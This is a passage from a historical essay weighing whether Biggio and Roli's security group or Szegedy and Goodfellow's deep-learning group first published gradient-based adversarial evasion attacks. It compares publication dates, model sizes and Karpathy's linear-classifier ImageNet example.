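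The group released its code, so a later, unpublished version with an RBF kernel may exist. The keynote also gives a false alarm rate of 1% on the PDF test, while the paper gives 0.5%, so the slides may come from a rerun or from memory. Neither possibility changes what the group published in 2013.

The security group's digit classifier used a linear kernel, so the earliest gradient attack on a nonlinear image classifier in either group's papers is the deep-learning group's, from December 2013. Had the kernel been nonlinear, the security group would have been first. The security group was still the first to publish a gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, but only on ones that took keyword counts as input.

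### How much does the dating rule matter?

Which paper came first depends on what counts as publication. The security group presented its paper at a conference in September 2013, about seven months before the deep-learning group presented its own in April 2014. The security group's text was also public first, by about three months. On arXiv, however, the deep-learning paper appeared more than three and a half years before the security paper.

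The fairest way to decide which paper came first is to compare the dates their texts became public, because other researchers could read and use each paper from that day, whether or not it had passed peer review. An arXiv date is misleading for a paper that had already appeared in published proceedings.

Counting private work might reverse the order. Szegedy remembers a date of 2011, and Goodfellow mentions an e-mail from 2012, both earlier than the February 2013 study that gave Biggio and Roli their idea. But Anguelov remembers a later date, the e-mail is private, and the 2012 poisoning paper had already suggested using the security group's method for evasion. Nobody can settle the question without dated notes or code from both groups.

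The choice of dating rule mainly affects who gets credit for the first gradient-based evasion of a neural network of any kind, and part of the dispute over transfer. It doesn't affect who first evaded a nonlinear SVM or who first fooled a deep network on photographs, because only one group did each of these.

### Did the security paper foretell the deep-network result?

In the security group's favour, Biggio and colleagues' method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including deep networks. Someone who read their paper in October 2013 could have tried the attack on AlexNet.

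But the September paper gave that reader no reason to expect the December result. The surprise in December was how small a change could fool a network, whereas in the September experiments networks had seemed harder to fool than SVMs. The September networks were also much smaller. One with 20 hidden units and 100 keyword counts as inputs has about 2,000 weights, while AlexNet has about 60 million. And since keyword counts are whole numbers, the smallest possible change is one keyword.

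The number of inputs matters too, as a small example from Karpathy's post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* helps to show. A linear classifier with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1 gives one set of values a score of −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of class 1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

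With 1,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a change of 0.005 to each input would have the same effect. With AlexNet's roughly 150,000 inputs, it would be about 0.00003. In practice, weights tend to be smaller when there are more of them, so the required change shrinks less than this. Still, a detector with about 100 inputs was a poor place to discover how small a change could be enough. The security group's digit classifier, with 784 inputs, was a better one, but the group did not investigate the question.

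Defenders of the security group can reply that the weakness has little to do with depth. *Explaining and Harnessing* says that people often treated it as a flaw of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem", and security researchers had been evading linear classifiers since 2004. Karpathy showed the same weakness in photo classification. He trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and fooled it by adding to each picture a small multiple of the weights for the class he wanted, such as goldfish. One version of the classifier assigned the altered pictures to the wrong class with 100% confidence, though they were virtually indistinguishable from the originals.

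The deep-network result is still a discovery, even though the cause is shared. Karpathy's best linear classifier identified only about 3% of photographs correctly, and he acknowledged that fooling it was less impressive than fooling a deep network. Before December 2013, researchers could reasonably have thought that a far more accurate classifier would not make such mistakes, and the earlier results on spam, PDF files and digits had not ruled that out.
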